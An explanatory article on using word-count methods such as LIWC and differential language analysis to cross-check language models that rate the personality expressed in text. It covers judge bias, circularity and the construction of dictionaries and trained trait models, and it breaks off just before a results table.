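# Word-based text analysis as a check on language models that rate personality

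## Why personality ratings by language models need a second method

Psychologists developed word-based text analysis to estimate people's personalities from the words they write. Some methods count words in categories that researchers fixed in advance, and others apply weights learned from the writing of people who also took a personality test. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the manner of a talkative or an anxious person, and researchers often ask another language model to rate how strongly the text shows that personality. Word-based analysis gives researchers a second score to compare with the model's rating. How much a match should reassure them depends on what each score measures and the errors each method tends to make.

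### Traits, questionnaires and observers

A review by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, describes personality as the lasting characteristics behind a person's thoughts, emotions and behaviour. Psychologists call each characteristic a trait and score it by degree. For example, they measure how sociable someone is rather than sorting people into sociable and unsociable.

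Most personality research uses five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and an interest in art and ideas. Conscientiousness covers order, self-discipline and thinking before acting. Extraverted people are sociable, assertive and cheerful, and agreeable people are trusting, modest and helpful. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, anger and low mood, and researchers often reverse the scale and call it emotional stability. *LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists six narrower facets under each trait, thirty in all, so two people with the same extraversion score can still differ a good deal.

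Psychologists usually measure a trait by asking people about themselves, which is called self-report. In the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, one item reads "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others." The respondent picks a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the answers to all the items for a trait combine into a score. Self-report is quick and cheap, but critics have long objected that it captures people's theories about themselves. In an observer rating, someone else, such as a friend or a stranger who has read the person's diary, answers similar questions about them. The two ratings can differ even when both people answer carefully, since a friend may miss private worry and the worrier may not notice their own bad manners.

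Language models will fill in a personality questionnaire, but their answers are hard to interpret. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, point out that psychologists built and validated these questionnaires for humans, and that it remains unclear whether they apply to models. Also, when Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, a model's new answers matched its old ones only moderately, with a weighted kappa of .40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Many researchers therefore set the questionnaire aside and have an observer, most often another language model, rate what the model writes.

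### How a judge model scores a text

A judge model is a language model that reads a text and rates the traits of its author. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) give a full example in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write both sides of 1,080 short conversations in English and 1,080 in Japanese. In some, a persona prompt gave one speaker a trait. The prompt for high extraversion was "You are active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative." The speaker might also have a role, as a salesperson or a customer in an electronics shop, and an instruction to sound emotional or rational.

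Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each conversation. Its instructions were to score the speaker from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits, based only on that speaker's verbal behaviour, to write a reason for each score, and to choose 3 when the evidence was weak. The prompt defined each trait in a few words (extraversion was "sociable, energetic, assertive").

Other studies use different methods. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025) limited its judge to two answers, introvert or extrovert. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) applied seven commercial models to the words of real people. They asked the models to answer personality questions as each person would, according to *Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan news report on the work.

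In the shop conversations, speakers to whom Nagao and colleagues had assigned no trait still scored as more conscientious when they were buying or selling than when they were chatting. Their writing may actually have been more orderly, or the judge may associate shop talk with conscientious people, whatever the speaker says. Having the same judge rate the conversations again would not distinguish between these explanations.

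### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence in this field is reported as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line; at 0, they have no straight-line relation; below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring r gives the variance explained, the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. When Nagao and colleagues had a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rescore the English conversations, its ratings correlated with Gemini's at .90 for neuroticism and .50 for agreeableness. The variance explained is about four-fifths for neuroticism and one quarter for agreeableness, a wider gap than the one between the correlations.

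A correlation ignores level. A judge that adds a full point to everybody's agreeableness would still correlate perfectly with a judge that does not.

A personality score is valid if it measures the trait it is named after. Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait, as when self-reports and observer ratings both place a person high on extraversion. Discriminant validity means that scores for different traits do not correlate too strongly. If a judge's ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness always rose and fell together, both might reflect a single general impression of pleasantness, even if each agreed well with someone else's ratings.

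When the author is human, researchers can check a judge's scores against the author's self-report, though the results vary widely. Wright and colleagues found agreement with self-report at least as good as established benchmarks, including the agreement between people and those who know them. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found no correlation as high as .30 for any trait. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked five models for a yes or no on each trait and found no set-up that was consistently reliable. When the author is a language model, there is no self-report that anyone has good reason to trust, so the check has to come from elsewhere.

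### Circularity

When one language model writes text to express a personality and another rates it, the check may be circular. Both models may have learned from much the same text, through similar training methods, and picked up the same idea of how an extravert sounds. If so, the first model writes to fit that idea and the second recognises it. Their agreement then shows that they share a stereotype, which may not resemble how extraverted people write or how human readers would judge the text.

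Shared wording in the prompts can make the ratings more circular. In the study by Nagao and colleagues, the persona prompts and the judge's glosses share at least one adjective for four of the five traits: "assertive" and "energetic" for extraversion, "organized" and "reliable" for conscientiousness, "anxious" for neuroticism, and "curious" for openness. The judge did not receive the persona prompts, but a high extraversion score may still mean little more than that two models associate "energetic" with the same kind of writing.

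The common precaution is to use a judge from a different company, as Nagao and colleagues did, because judge models are known to favour their own output. The best recent measurement of this bias is in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had every model rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. To control for quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three in the worst case. Showing the names made the bias slightly smaller, so the judges were probably responding to something in the writing, such as style or formatting.

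Language models acting as judges can favor their own output even when the instructions are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas. Judges were still more likely to wrongly pass their own failed outputs than those of unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The preference can also extend to models from the same developer, the level at which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies it, so barring a model from judging itself does not help much if related models may judge it.

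The size of the effect is in dispute. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier experiments with an added control. Where a judge had voted for its own wrong answer, they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Often the judge voted for that one too, which suggests that it had trouble with a hard question. Only about half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. None of this work tested trait ratings, so extending it to personality is an inference. If familiar style shifts a judge's verdict on quality, it could also shift the judge's verdict on warmth or diligence, which rests on style even more.

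Adding judges looks like the obvious remedy, and it works when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose n judges have errors that correlate with one another at an average of ρ. A standard formula gives the number of fully independent judges that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but as only one if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ at .21 for ten judges choosing the better of two answers, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies, ρ was .56, making them equivalent to 1.4. Each of the three was right more than 90% of the time, so higher accuracy had not made their remaining errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues mention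 shared training data and methods as possible reasons, but their experiment does not identify the cause.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families on questions of logical inference that 100 people had also answered. The nine models' votes were worth about two independent votes. Every model contradicted the human majority on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how shared errors affect grading when one model judges another. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have made the same mistake.

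These tasks had an agreed right answer, and personality ratings may behave differently. Wright and colleagues found that the average of their seven models agreed with self-report better than the single models did. This fits the formula, because averaging cancels the errors that differ from judge to judge but leaves the shared ones. A panel can therefore improve on its members and still be wrong in one direction. The texts in that study were also written by people. When a language model writes the text, it may share the panel's errors.

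Human ratings can help avoid circularity when language models rate personality. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of methods for steering a model's personality, identifies "evaluation circularity" as a risk and addresses it by having three human experts rate 200 responses. Ratings from two judge models, made by different companies, each correlated above .87 with the experts' consensus. This is strong evidence for those responses, but they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately steered toward particular traits. Agreement can be weaker on ordinary output. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of .51 between human and judge ratings. Human rating is also slow and expensive, and many studies do without it.

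### The argument from agreement

Word measures take little computation, and they process text differently from a language model. In this field, a "non-neural" score is one calculated from counts and fixed weights, without a neural network. The best-known program of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The term excludes neural classifiers trained to label personality. Anyone can trace a non-neural score back to the words that produced it.

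So a researcher might reason that the word measure and the judge model agree, and that the judge is therefore right. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. Word measures track traits in people.
2. They still do so when a language model wrote the text.
3. The comparison is hard enough that a wrong judge would fail it.
4. Word measures and judge models do not make the same mistakes.

If word counts are a poor measure of human personality, their agreement with a language model's ratings is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate. If they work on human writing but not on model-written text, their validation on people does not apply. The comparison must also be hard, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a researcher tells one copy of a model to be wildly outgoing and another to be withdrawn. A judge that only counted exclamation marks might sort the two correctly, and so might a word measure,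 but their agreement would show only that the texts were very different.

A second method is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and even a different kind of tool may make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a cheaper and faster type of automated judge and found that both made mistakes in the same places. A word measure and a judge model could likewise both mistake cheerful vocabulary for extraversion in a chatbot that is cheerful with everyone.

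A little algebra shows how much rests on this. Put all scores on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1. Each method's score is then part trait and part error, and the expected agreement between the methods is

r(judge, words) = r(judge, trait) × r(words, trait) + shared error

where shared error is the covariance of the two error parts. Take a judge that correlates .60 with the trait and a word measure that correlates .40 with it. If their errors are unrelated, the two should agree at only .24. A weak correlation between the methods is therefore what a good judge and a mediocre word measure would produce, and it does not count heavily against the judge. A strong one can be more worrying. If the same word measure agreed with the judge at .50, unrelated errors would require the judge to correlate with the trait at 1.25, which is impossible. Either the word measure is better than anyone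 thought, or the two methods are making some of the same mistakes.

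## Counting words in fixed categories

The argument from agreement assumes that word measures track people's traits. The older kind of word measure, the closed-vocabulary method, counts words in fixed categories such as anger. James Pennebaker and colleagues developed LIWC, a program that uses this method, in the 1990s while studying how writing about stress affects people's health.

Pennebaker and King (1999), in *Linguistic styles*, asked whether the same counts could reveal personality. They first ran the program on diaries from 15 inpatients in treatment for substance abuse, writing assignments from 35 students and journal abstracts from 40 social psychologists. More than 36 measures of language showed good internal consistency, so people had fairly stable habits of word use. The 15 best measures fell into four groups in essays by 838 students, and again in writing by another 381. Finally,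 Pennebaker and King compared word use with Big Five questionnaires from more than 1,200 students. The links were modest, but they concluded that linguistic style was a meaningful way of studying personality in its own right.

### From a dictionary to a percentage

LIWC's dictionary lists entries and the categories each one belongs to. *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC)* (Pennebaker and Francis, 1999), the manual for an early version, lists the word "abandon" under five categories. An entry can also be a stem followed by an asterisk, which matches any ending, so "bore\*" covers "bored" and "boredom". The current version, LIWC-22, also has entries for emoticons and some short phrases.

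Many of the categories are nested. Every anger word is also a negative emotion word, and every negative emotion word is an emotion word. A word can also belong to unrelated categories. According to LIWC's guide, *How It Works*, "celebrate" counts toward both positive emotion and achievement.

Before the analysis, the user corrects misspellings and separates words joined by punctuation, since the program cannot read "dog/cat" as two words. LIWC then goes through the text one word at a time. When a word matches an entry, the program adds one to the count for each of that entry's categories. At the end it turns each count into a percentage:

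category score = 100 × (matching words ÷ total words)

A speech of 1,000 words with 50 positive emotion words therefore scores 5.0 for positive emotion. The same steps work on a single sentence, such as the 14-word "I am not happy, but I love this job and we will finish it".

| Category | Words counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I" words | I, I | 2/14 = 14.3% |
| Personal pronouns | I, I, we | 3/14 = 21.4% |
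| All pronouns | I, I, this, we, it | 5/14 = 35.7% |
| Negations | not | 1/14 = 7.1% |
| Positive emotion | happy, love | 2/14 = 14.3% |

The first two rows are right, but two of the others are questionable. In "this job", the word "this" is a determiner rather than a pronoun. The program also counts "happy" although the writer is not happy. It counts "not" in a separate category and doesn't connect it to "happy".

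### How researchers built and checked the categories

People choose the words in each category, and the lists have grown with each version. LIWC2007 had almost 4,500 words and stems, including 406 for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion. *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015* (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015) reports almost 6,400 entries. LIWC-22 has more than 12,000 entries in over 100 categories. Its developers drew on newspaper articles, Twitter posts and out-of-copyright books, among other texts.

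One standard check asks whether the words in a category rise and fall together from text to text. Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists also use for questionnaires, puts a number on this. For a category of k words,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single words ÷ variance of their total)

If the words occur independently of one another, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is zero. The more they occur together, the closer alpha comes to 1. LIWC's developers warn against reading too much into a high or low alpha, because people don't use words the way they answer questionnaires. A questionnaire can ask about worry five times in different words, but someone who has just called a holiday wonderful has little reason to call it delightful as well.

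A long word list can also make a category seem broader than it is. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench*, a guide for people who build their own categories, notes that a few words usually contribute most of a category's score. In 12.7 million Facebook posts, the two most frequent positive emotion entries in LIWC2007 were "love", with about 798,000 uses, and "like", with about 775,000. People also use "like" for comparisons and as filler, so "cheerful" is a much clearer sign of good mood, but it is so rare that it hardly affects anyone's score.

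Hunter and Grant (2025) report in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets* that nearly all the published checks of LIWC come from its developers and supporters. They also found that in many studies, researchers justify using LIWC by pointing out how many other studies use it.

### How often the count is wrong

The Facebook figures come from *Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), which also measured how often a matched word means what its category implies. The researchers drew 1,000 posts containing a LIWC emotion word, and three people judged whether the word added to the positive or negative emotion of its sentence. By majority vote, it did in 70.4% of cases (67.9% for positive words and 72.8% for negative ones). The standard was lenient, since "Happy New Year" counted as positive emotion. The task was also hard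 for people, and all three judges agreed on only about three-quarters of the posts.

One team member then sorted 100 of the wrong matches by cause. The most common cause was a word used in a different sense (38 cases), as in "living in a music video", where "living" does not mean enjoying life. Negation caused 16 errors ("don't be afraid to fail"), and 15 involved the wrong part of speech, such as "play" as a noun. In a few posts, the writer wished for a feeling and so presumably lacked it. Stems caused only five errors, such as the negative emotion entry "numb\*" matching "number".

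Word lists cannot detect sarcasm. If someone wrote "I love this job" after working a third weekend, "love" would still count as positive emotion. Sarcasm was rare enough, however, that Schwartz and colleagues put it in the "other" category.

Matches can be much less accurate than this. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bantum and Owen of an online breast cancer support group, in which LIWC picked up 88% of the words that expressed emotion (its recall), but only 31% of the words it picked up actually expressed emotion (its precision). Schwartz and colleagues had measured only precision, because they looked only at words that LIWC had matched.

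Hunter and Grant measured precision and recall for LIWC-22 on 2,771 words by eight users of a white nationalist forum. For emotion words they found the opposite pattern. Of the words the program counted, 98% belonged in the category (precision), but it caught only 59% of the words that belonged (recall). For anger, it caught 10 words and missed 14. Part of the contrast comes from how they defined a miss. They counted one whenever the dictionary left out a word close in meaning to one it included, which depends on judgement and penalises any finite list. The sample is also tiny, and the language of an extremist forum differs greatly from that of the newspapers and novels the dictionary drew on.

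The results for grammatical words were more mixed. Personal pronouns scored over 99% on both measures. Precision for auxiliary verbs was under 50% because LIWC counts "have" and "be" as auxiliaries even when they are the main verb, as "am" is in the example sentence. Phrases in LIWC-22 cause another problem because the program appears not to count the words inside a matched phrase toward other categories, so "you" in "you mean" adds nothing to the social category.

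Schwartz and colleagues tried deleting ambiguous words from the dictionary as a simple fix. For each word, they estimated the chance that a random use has the word's most common part of speech and, if so, the chance that it has the most common meaning. They multiplied the two and squared the result, because both the dictionary's word and the writer's word need to have that meaning. Dropping every word that scored .50 or less raised precision from 70.4% to 77.3%, but also discarded more than half of the matches. A stricter cut-off did not help further.

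### Whether the errors average out

LIWC's makers accept that the program is "a relatively crude instrument" but argue that its mistakes rarely matter. Their example is "mad", which LIWC counts as anger even in "he's mad for her". A writer happily in love will probably use other positive words and few other angry ones, so the overall scores should still be accurate.

A longer text can average out errors that vary at random from one sentence to the next, but not errors that come from a writer's habits. If someone regularly writes "not bad" to mean "good", each use adds to their negative score, and more text makes the wrong score more stable. Hunter and Grant make the related objection that audience, genre and topic all affect which words people choose, so the surrounding words may not correct a misreading.

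Even with no misreadings, a short text gives an unstable score. In a sentence of 14 words, each word is worth 7.1 percentage points. Suppose a writer uses positive emotion words 5% of the time in the long run. If each word were an independent draw, the typical chance error in a text of n words would be

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n)

The error is 5.8 percentage points for 14 words, which is more than the rate itself, 2.2 points for 100 words and 0.7 for 1,000. These figures are only rough, because real words depend on their neighbours. LIWC's makers advise scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words. *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) and Other Lexicons*, from the makers of Conversational Featurizer, a toolkit that includes LIWC's word lists, recommends at least 100 words, though by the formula the error at that length is still nearly half the size of the rate.

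Text of that length is common in personality research. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) used three collections of writing by people who had taken a Big Five questionnaire. Student essays from Pennebaker and King averaged 672 words, students' introductions to an online class averaged 89, and single Facebook statuses averaged 17.

### The four summary scores

LIWC-22 also combines its categories into four summary scores. According to the guide to the program's output from LIWC, they have the following meanings:

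- **Analytic** reflects formal, logical writing as opposed to a more personal and intuitive style. It comes from the pattern of function words, the small grammatical words such as articles and pronouns.
- **Clout** reflects social status, confidence or leadership. It grew out of studies of people interacting with one another.
- **Authentic** began as a measure of honesty, from experiments in which people told the truth or lied. LIWC's makers now regard it mainly as a sign of how little people monitor themselves, so prepared speeches score low and chats between close friends score high.
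- **Tone** sets positive words against negative ones, and a score below 50 suggests a negative tone.

These scores are percentiles from 1 to 99, not percentages of words like the category scores. To calculate each one, the program combines several categories and compares the result with a standard distribution. A text one standard deviation above the average scores about 84.

The exact formulas are proprietary. LIWC's makers say that researchers can work out the scores from the original articles, but Hunter and Grant object that the weight of each category is unpublished. Without the weights, it is hard to tell how much errors in the categories affect the scores. The Analytic score, for example, draws on prepositions and auxiliary verbs. In Hunter and Grant's sample, about a fifth of the preposition matches and half of the auxiliary verb matches were wrong.

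Short texts can produce extreme summary scores. pyliwc's *Text Analysis using custom dictionaries*, the documentation for a tool that runs LIWC from Python, scores a 19-word sentence from Barack Obama's first inaugural address that includes "we have chosen hope over fear, unity of purpose over conflict and discord". Its Clout score is 99, the maximum, and its Tone score is about 26, which is clearly negative. The Tone score is probably low because LIWC counts "fear", "conflict" and "discord" as negative words, although Obama was rejecting all three. LIWC-22 leaves a summary score blank when a text contains too little to calculate it, but a sentence of this length can evidently contain enough.

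### From categories to traits

None of these numbers is a Big Five score. Clout's developers built it to detect status, which is different from extraversion even though the two may sound alike. A shy professor, for example, may write with great authority. To check a judge model's trait ratings, a researcher has to relate the categories to traits, and there are three common ways to do this.

The simplest approach is to pick one category as a marker for a trait, such as positive emotion words for extraversion. This assumes that the category correlates with the trait in the kind of text being studied and that nothing else affects it much, but topic and occasion often do. For example, an introvert's wedding speech will contain more positive emotion words than an extravert's complaint to the bank.

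A marker can also correlate with a trait by chance. Comparing 100 categories with five traits gives 500 pairs, and about 25 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance alone. A marker is much more convincing if the researcher chose it before looking at the results.

The second way is to add up many categories, each weighted by its published correlation with the trait:

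trait score = r₁z₁ + r₂z₂ + … + rₖzₖ

Here each z is the number of standard deviations the text lies above or below the average for its category, and each r is the correlation that an earlier study found. This uses more of the evidence and requires no new questionnaires. However, it requires an average and a standard deviation from a set of comparison texts, and the choice of texts matters because a chatty email looks emotional next to news reports and unemotional next to love letters. It also assumes that correlations from the earlier writers, often American students, hold for new writers.

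Categories also overlap, so the sum can count the same word several times. An extra anger word raises the scores for anger, negative emotion and emotion. Suppose three categories each correlate .20 with a trait, the first two correlate .80 with each other, and the third is unrelated to both. The weighted sum gives all three a weight of .20, but the weights that best predict the trait are .11 for each of the overlapping categories and .20 for the third. The weighted sum therefore gives the overlapping pair nearly twice the influence it should have relative to the third.

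Regression reduces the problem of overlap between categories because it estimates their weights together. The researcher collects texts from people who have also taken a personality questionnaire, and a computer finds the set of weights that best predicts their scores. This produces a trained trait model. The method needs a large sample and a test on people whose data were not used to fit the model. With more than 100 categories and only a few hundred writers, the model can fit chance patterns in the sample. Its predictions also depend on new texts resembling those used to fit it.

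Trait scores also depend on how a model is fitted. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Gjurković (2025) trained models on Reddit users' comments, using LIWC categories among other features. Predictions correlated with Big Five scores at about .2 to .4, and the results changed considerably with the choice of features and settings. Two research teams could therefore get different trait scores from the same comments and questionnaires.

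Regression also makes the misreadings matter less. Schwartz and colleagues, like Hunter and Grant, asked whether a word meant what its category implies, but a fitted model needs only a stable relation between the count and the trait. If people who often write "not happy" tend to be less emotionally stable than people who never mention happiness, the count of "happy" carries some information about emotional stability even when the program has misread every sentence. LIWC's makers similarly argue that words carry psychological information beyond their literal meaning. But the relation has to hold wherever researchers apply the model. If a different group of writers negates "happy" less often, the same weight will produce misleading scores for that group.

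### Open alternatives

LIWC is a commercial product, but several similar word lists are free. Empath, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2016, has about 200 ready-made categories. Its makers began each category with a few seed words, used a neural network trained on fiction to find related words, and had crowd workers remove words that did not fit. The finished tool counts words, as LIWC does. The NRC lexicon, from the National Research Council of Canada, links words to eight emotions, such as fear and trust, and to positive or negative feeling.

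Harbison and Goel chose Empath categories that closely follow LIWC's and added NRC to fill gaps in the coverage of emotions. They cite Empath's makers, who found an average correlation of .906 between Empath's categories and the matching ones in LIWC. At that level, one score accounts for about 82% of the variance in the other, so Empath is a reasonable substitute where a matching category exists.

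The figure is little evidence of accuracy, because both tools would count "happy" in "I am not happy", and such errors push their scores in the same direction. Checking a judge model against LIWC and then against Empath therefore adds much less than a second independent check would. The figure is also an average across categories, so some pairs may agree less well.

### The case for dictionaries

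Supporters of word counting mostly accept these faults and argue that its advantages outweigh them. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, call LIWC "a transparent text analysis program". If a text scores high on anger, a researcher can list the words responsible, read each one in context and decide whether the score is fair. A judge model can generate an explanation for its rating, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the rating.

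Word counting is also repeatable, because applying the same dictionary to the same text always gives the same score. Harbison and Goel point out that companies frequently revise their language models and withdraw old versions, so a published result may come from a version that nobody can run again. Word counting is also cheap, since an ordinary laptop can score a large collection of texts with no charge for each one.

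These advantages apply more to some parts of LIWC than to others. Users can fully inspect how the program calculates a percentage of pronouns, but not how it calculates a Clout score, and Hunter and Grant note that other linguists have rejected the program partly for that reason. They add that users of the 2001 and 2007 versions could not see which words the program had counted. The dictionary also nearly doubled in size between LIWC2015 and LIWC-22, so researchers have to report which version they used for others to be able to repeat their analysis.

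Counting words from a fixed list produces the same mistakes every time, but they are easier to find when the list is open. Hunter and Grant noticed that LIWC-22 kept missing one racial term that belonged in its category for positive and negative feeling. They looked the word up in the published list and found that it was misspelled there. The misspelling caused 20 of the 21 cases in which the program failed to count a word from its own list for that category. A judge model may have similar gaps, but it has no word list to check for them.

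## Learning trait-related words from human writers

A closed-vocabulary method can link traits only to words its makers thought to list. LIWC has no category for parties, for example, so it cannot show that extraverts write about them more often. An open-vocabulary method instead takes every word that enough people use and compares its frequency with the writers' trait scores.

The best-known version is differential language analysis, which Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*. Their volunteers had taken a Big Five questionnaire of 20 to 100 items on myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered psychological tests. They also agreed to share their status updates, short posts that all of a user's Facebook friends could see. The researchers kept people who wrote mainly in English, gave their age and gender,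 were under 65 and had posted at least 1,000 words. That left about 75,000 people and 15.4 million posts from 2009 to 2011. The average person had written 4,129 words, about 20 per post.

### Words, phrases and topics

A program first splits each post into words. Ordinary programs break ":-)" into three punctuation marks, so the researchers used one that keeps emoticons whole. The program then looks for phrases of two or three words that occur together more often than chance would produce. For two words, the measure is

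PMI = log [p(phrase) ÷ (p(word₁) × p(word₂))]

where PMI stands for pointwise mutual information and each p is a relative frequency. Suppose that "happy" makes up one word in 1,000 and "birthday" one in 2,000. By chance, "happy birthday" would appear once in 2 million pairs of words. If it actually appears once in 4,000, it is 500 times as common as chance predicts, and its PMI is log 500, or about 6.2. Phrases can give a clearer signal than single words. "Sick of" went with neuroticism, whereas "sick" on its own may only mean that someone has a cold.

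The program divides each person's count for a word or phrase by the total number of words that person wrote. Schwartz and colleagues dropped words and phrases that fewer than 1% of people had used, which left 24,530.

Most of these are still rare, so the researchers also grouped words into topics, or sets of words that tend to appear in the same posts. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The researchers set the number of topics at 2,000. The algorithm gives every word in every post a provisional topic, then repeatedly revises these choices, favouring topics that are already common in the same post and topics in which the same word is already common. One topic consisted of the days of the week and the word "week", although the algorithm had no information about what the words meant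 or who wrote them.

A person's use of a topic is then a weighted sum over all the words they wrote:

p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

Using more topics separates a word's meanings more finely. *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis* (Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the word "play". With 50 topics, LDA mixed ball games, music and video games. With 500 it separated them, and with 2,000 it also distinguished between kinds of video game. Some ambiguity returns when researchers score a person, because the formula divides every use of "play" among the topics in the same proportions, whatever the sentence. The other words in the post help to correct this by adding to the right topic's score.

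### Testing thousands of features

Each word, phrase or topic is a feature, and differential language analysis runs a separate regression for each one:

trait = a + b × feature + c × age + d × gender + error

When the variables are standardized, b shows how strongly the feature is associated with the trait among people of the same age and gender. Without these controls, a word could seem to indicate a trait when it only indicates age. For example, teenagers write "homework" more than adults do. If teenagers are also less conscientious on average, "homework" would seem to indicate low conscientiousness even if the most conscientious teenagers used it as often as other teenagers.

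With 24,530 tests, about 1,200 features would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Schwartz and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They started from a stricter threshold of .001, so with 20,000 features a result counted as significant only if its p-value was below .00000005.

Such a strict test needs a very large sample. The researchers tried smaller samples using gender instead of personality, because gender is much easier to detect in text, and applied a more lenient correction. They found no significant words or phrases with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000 and 13,152 with 50,000. In a large sample, however, even a tiny correlation can pass the test. With 72,000 people, a correlation of about .02 is enough, and it explains only 0.04% of the variance.

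The table gives some typical results. The rows for agreeableness and conscientiousness come from Eichstaedt and colleagues, who ran the same kind of analysis on 65,896 myPersonality users.

| Trait | More common among high scorers | More common among low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | party, love you, boys, ladies | computer, internet, reading, anime |
| Neuroticism | hate, depressed, sick of | blessed, beach, church, team |
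| Openness | music, art, writing, universe | 2day, ur, every 1 |
| Agreeableness | wonderful, amazing, thank you | rude, selfish, swear words |
| Conscientiousness | family, weekend, vacation | swear words |

Many of these words fit the definitions of the traits, but others are less obvious, such as the words about Japanese cartoons that are linked to introversion. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that sport and other enjoyable activities may make people more emotionally stable. But stable people would also write more about these activities if they were more inclined to join a team, or if money and free time led to both holidays and peace of mind.

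### From single words to a trait score

Differential language analysis finds words associated with a trait, but scoring a person on that trait takes a trained model. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) trained one for each Big Five trait on the posts and questionnaire scores of 66,732 myPersonality users. They tested the models on another 4,824 users.

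Each person had 51,060 features: the frequencies of 24,530 words and phrases, a yes-or-no marker for whether the person had ever used each of them, and the 2,000 topics. Park and colleagues first removed features that had little or no correlation with the trait, which left 12,161 for agreeableness and 22,704 for conscientiousness. They then used principal components analysis, which merges features that rise and fall together, to reduce each set to 5,106 composite features. They chose the cut-offs by trying several values within the training sample.

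Finally, they fitted the weights by ridge regression, which finds the values of b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

Here yᵢ is person i's questionnaire score and xᵢⱼ is that person's value on feature j. The first part is the sum of squared prediction errors, as in ordinary regression. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because many words are nearly interchangeable. If the same people use "awesome" and "amazing", ordinary regression may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight to fit a few unusual writers. Ridge regression discourages this by penalizing large weights. A weight of .4 on one of the two words adds .16λ to the penalty, while .2 on each adds only .08λ and gives almost the same predictions. The method therefore spreads weight across similar words. It also pulls predictions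 toward the average, so a very extraverted person usually gets a score that is only moderately high.

A small example shows how the weights produce a score. Take this text of 20 words: "Home from the party at last. So tired, but I love you all. Back to my computer and my book." Suppose that an extraversion model has only three features, a starting value of zero and these invented weights, in standard deviations of extraversion per percentage point of the text: +0.06 for "party", +0.04 for "love you" and −0.05 for "computer". Each feature occurs once, which is 5% of the text, so

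score = (0.06 × 5) + (0.04 × 5) − (0.05 × 5) = 0.25

The writer's score in the invented model is 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation above average. If the writer had written "laptop" instead of "computer", the score would have doubled to 0.50. In a text of 4,000 words, a single "computer" would change the score by only about 0.001, which is one reason to require a lot of text from each person. Topics also reduce the effect of single word choices, since "laptop" and "computer" are likely to belong to the same topics.

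Park and colleagues describe their model as a "black box" because its composite features obscure the link between a word and the score. But every step after the counting is linear, so a researcher with the model's files can combine the steps and recover a weight for each word. Researchers also publish models as weighted word lists. *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, describes lists in which "bored", "annoying" and "lonely" raise the neuroticism score and "success", "workout" and "praise" lower it.

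### How well the scores hold up

The table shows Park and colleagues' results for people whose data were not used to fit the models. All figures are correlations, and the two columns involving friends cover 745 people whom a friend had also rated.

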